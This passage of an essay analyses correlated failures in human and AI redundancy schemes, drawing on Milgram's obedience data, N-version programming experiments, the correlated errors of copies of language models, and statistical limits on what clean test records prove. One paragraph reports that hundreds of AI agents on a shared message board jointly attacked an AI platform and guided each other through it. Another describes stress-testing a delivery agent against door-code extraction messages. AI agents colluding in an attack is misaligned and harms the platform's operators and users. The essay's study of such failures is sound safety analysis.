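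Even if k were 50, 62 percent of the powerful would not be psychopaths. So although selection could put a dangerous person at the top, it would not easily explain why nearly everyone around him goes along.

### Two people under the same pressure

A two-person rule is much weaker when both people face the same pressure. Suppose that each person fails 1 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 65 percent of the time under strong pressure. The 65 percent is the rate of full obedience in Milgram's 1963 experiment. Suppose also that strong pressure is present 5 percent of the time. The 1 percent and the 5 percent are invented. One person then fails

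0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 4.2% of the time.

If the pressure reaches both people at once, they fail together

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.65² ≈ 2.1% of the time.

The second key-holder prevents only about half of the failures, and adding more people helps slowly. If the two key-holders failed independently, the second would prevent 23 failures out of 24, and the chance of both failing would be 4.2 percent multiplied by itself, or 0.18 percent, about a twelfth of the true figure.

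| People who must all fail | Under shared pressure | If they failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.007% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.00001% |

Software engineers worked out the general rule in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write the same one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard and the other program may fail too. The chance that both fail is

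(average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate from case to case.

In the example, the square is about 0.0018 and the variance is about 0.0195. Nearly all the joint failures come from the difference between calm and pressure, so a person who fails at a constant rate would make a better partner than one with the same average rate who is excellent when calm but unreliable under pressure.

There is good evidence that people who never meet make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California separately write a program that decides when to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They ran a million tests on the programs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently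 at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed. Several of the mistakes were quite subtle. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students also largely agreed on which parts of the task were hardest.

The calculation leaves out that people guarding a vault can also influence each other. When somebody else pressed the switches in Milgram's laboratory, 92.5 percent of the volunteers continued to the end. If a second key-holder follows the first that readily under pressure, the two fail together 3.0 percent of the time, and the rule prevents only slightly more than a quarter of the failures. But only 10 percent of volunteers continued to the end after seeing two other teachers refuse, so a key-holder who refuses openly may also help colleagues elsewhere to refuse.

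Choosing a second person whom the pressure doesn't reach helps far more. If that person fails 1 percent of the time whatever happens to the first, both fail only 0.042 percent of the time, a fiftieth of the figure for two people under the same pressure. A bank might do this by giving the keys to people in different buildings with different bosses. The 500 men of Battalion 101 had the same commander, orders and comrades, so having so many men did little to protect anyone.

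### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI model have more in common than people who share a boss, because the copies share everything they learned in training. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed.

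The two copies failed together on 36.3 percent of all missions, compared with 14.6 percent if they had failed independently. That is only two and a half times as many, but the most possible was about 38 percent, the rate at which each copy failed. A better measure is how often one fails when the other has failed, which was about 95 percent for the copies and about 50 percent for the two key-holders in the invented example. Some of the joint failures may have happened because one copy handed bad work to the other, but the link between failures weakened when the researchers replaced one copy with a different model. Choosing that model from a different company did not weaken the link further.

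Adding copies doesn't solve the problem. If N forecasters make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of a small Llama model, which makes ten copies worth 1.4 forecasters. By the formula, even a million copies would be worth no more than 1.43. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten would be worth 2.2.

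Begin and colleagues also found that training a model to give the answers people prefer raised the correlation, for example from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model. The models were answering quiz questions about popular misconceptions, so it is far from certain that the same holds for conduct. If it does, training that improves the average copy could also make the copies' remaining failures more alike.

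Different companies' models make similar mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

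*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such figures depend on what they are compared with, since hard questions alone will make any two models fail together. This matters to someone studying why models resemble each other, but much less to someone relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the second model misses the mistakes they share whatever the cause.

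Whether people are more independent than AI systems is less clear. Work cited by Kim and colleagues found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. That is under four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students' programs.

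Voting suggests the opposite, that the students' programs fail more independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut failures about tenfold on average for the students' programs and only threefold for the agents'. The agents also used many models and three programming languages, while the students all used the same language. So the two experiments don't settle which group is more independent, and neither tested whether anyone would obey a terrible order.

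The clearest case of AI agents misbehaving together comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined one attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, although these agents came from more than one model and had guided each other through the attack.

Similarity between copies of a model also makes faults easier to correct, because a developer who finds one can fix it in every copy. Nobody can retrain every neighbour who might open a door to a man with a badge.

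### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the company that sells the delivery agent sends it 1,000 different messages asking for the woman's door code, and it never gives the code away. If the agent fails at a rate of p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 3/n, so the company can rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, as long as n is above 30.

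The upper limit for the agent is 0.3 percent, though the true rate may be much lower. If 100,000 customers each received one such message, up to 300 of their agents could give away a code. A thief who found one wording that worked could probably use it on nearly all the agents.

Stronger guarantees need far more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 percent sure that a system fails no more than once in 1,000, and 46,000 for once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the emergency shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Airliners are allowed about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and by the 3/n rule, testing for that would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli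 conclude that tests can't establish such low rates. They also reject the shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of two separately written programs, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently.

A million copies of an AI model could accumulate 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and a thousand rewordings of one message may count as only a few. The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment. A million clean answers about door codes are almost no evidence of what a model would do if it could seize a country.

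People face the same limit. If 30 people have held the woman's keys and none has robbed her, her own experience rules out only robbery rates above about 10 percent. Her belief that the rate is nearer 1 percent depends on what she knows about people in general.

Nobody, human or AI, has ever held absolute power over the world, so the number of trials, n, is zero. With no trials, every failure rate p fits the record equally well, and a forecast depends entirely on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that building existing knowledge into the prior is especially valuable when an event has never occurred, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. After ten trials without a failure, for example, two standard neutral priors give expected failure rates of 8.3 and 4.5 percent. For a human ruler of the world, the closest existing knowledge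 is a rough estimate that 7 to 20 percent of modern autocrats presided over a mass killing, though all of them needed helpers.

### When the better average is the worse choice

Suppose a bank can guard its 100 branches with 100 people or with 100 copies of one model. In this invented example, each person fails on 2 percent of nights, independently of the others, while the copies fail on only 1 percent of nights but all at once. On average, the bank would lose two branches' takings a night with the people and one with the copies, so it should choose the copies if it can absorb any loss. But if losing the takings of more than half its branches in one night would ruin it, it should choose the people, because that would happen on one night in 100 with the copies and practically never with the people.

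The people lose this advantage if they face a common pressure. With the numbers from the two-person rule, more than half of them would fail on about 5 percent of nights, which makes them worse than the copies both on average and in the extreme case. So the bank needs to know whether its guards fail separately, and it can't assume they do just because they are different people.

Averages can also mislead someone who has to rely on a single system. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 68 percent of the possible trios of programs never failed under majority voting. Trios were much better overall than single programs, but the other 32 percent failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program.

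A wide spread can be an advantage to someone who can test candidates and reject the bad ones. In the invented scores for ruling well, people averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AIs averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 25. About 21 percent of those AIs would score above 80, compared with roughly one person in 740, so an accurate test would find an excellent AI quickly. But about 5.5 percent of the AIs would score below 20, again compared with one person in 740. Without a test, someone who cared most about avoiding a terrible ruler should choose a random person, despite the lower average. Real rulers would not be chosen at random, and nobody has measured how many people or AIs would score near the bottom.
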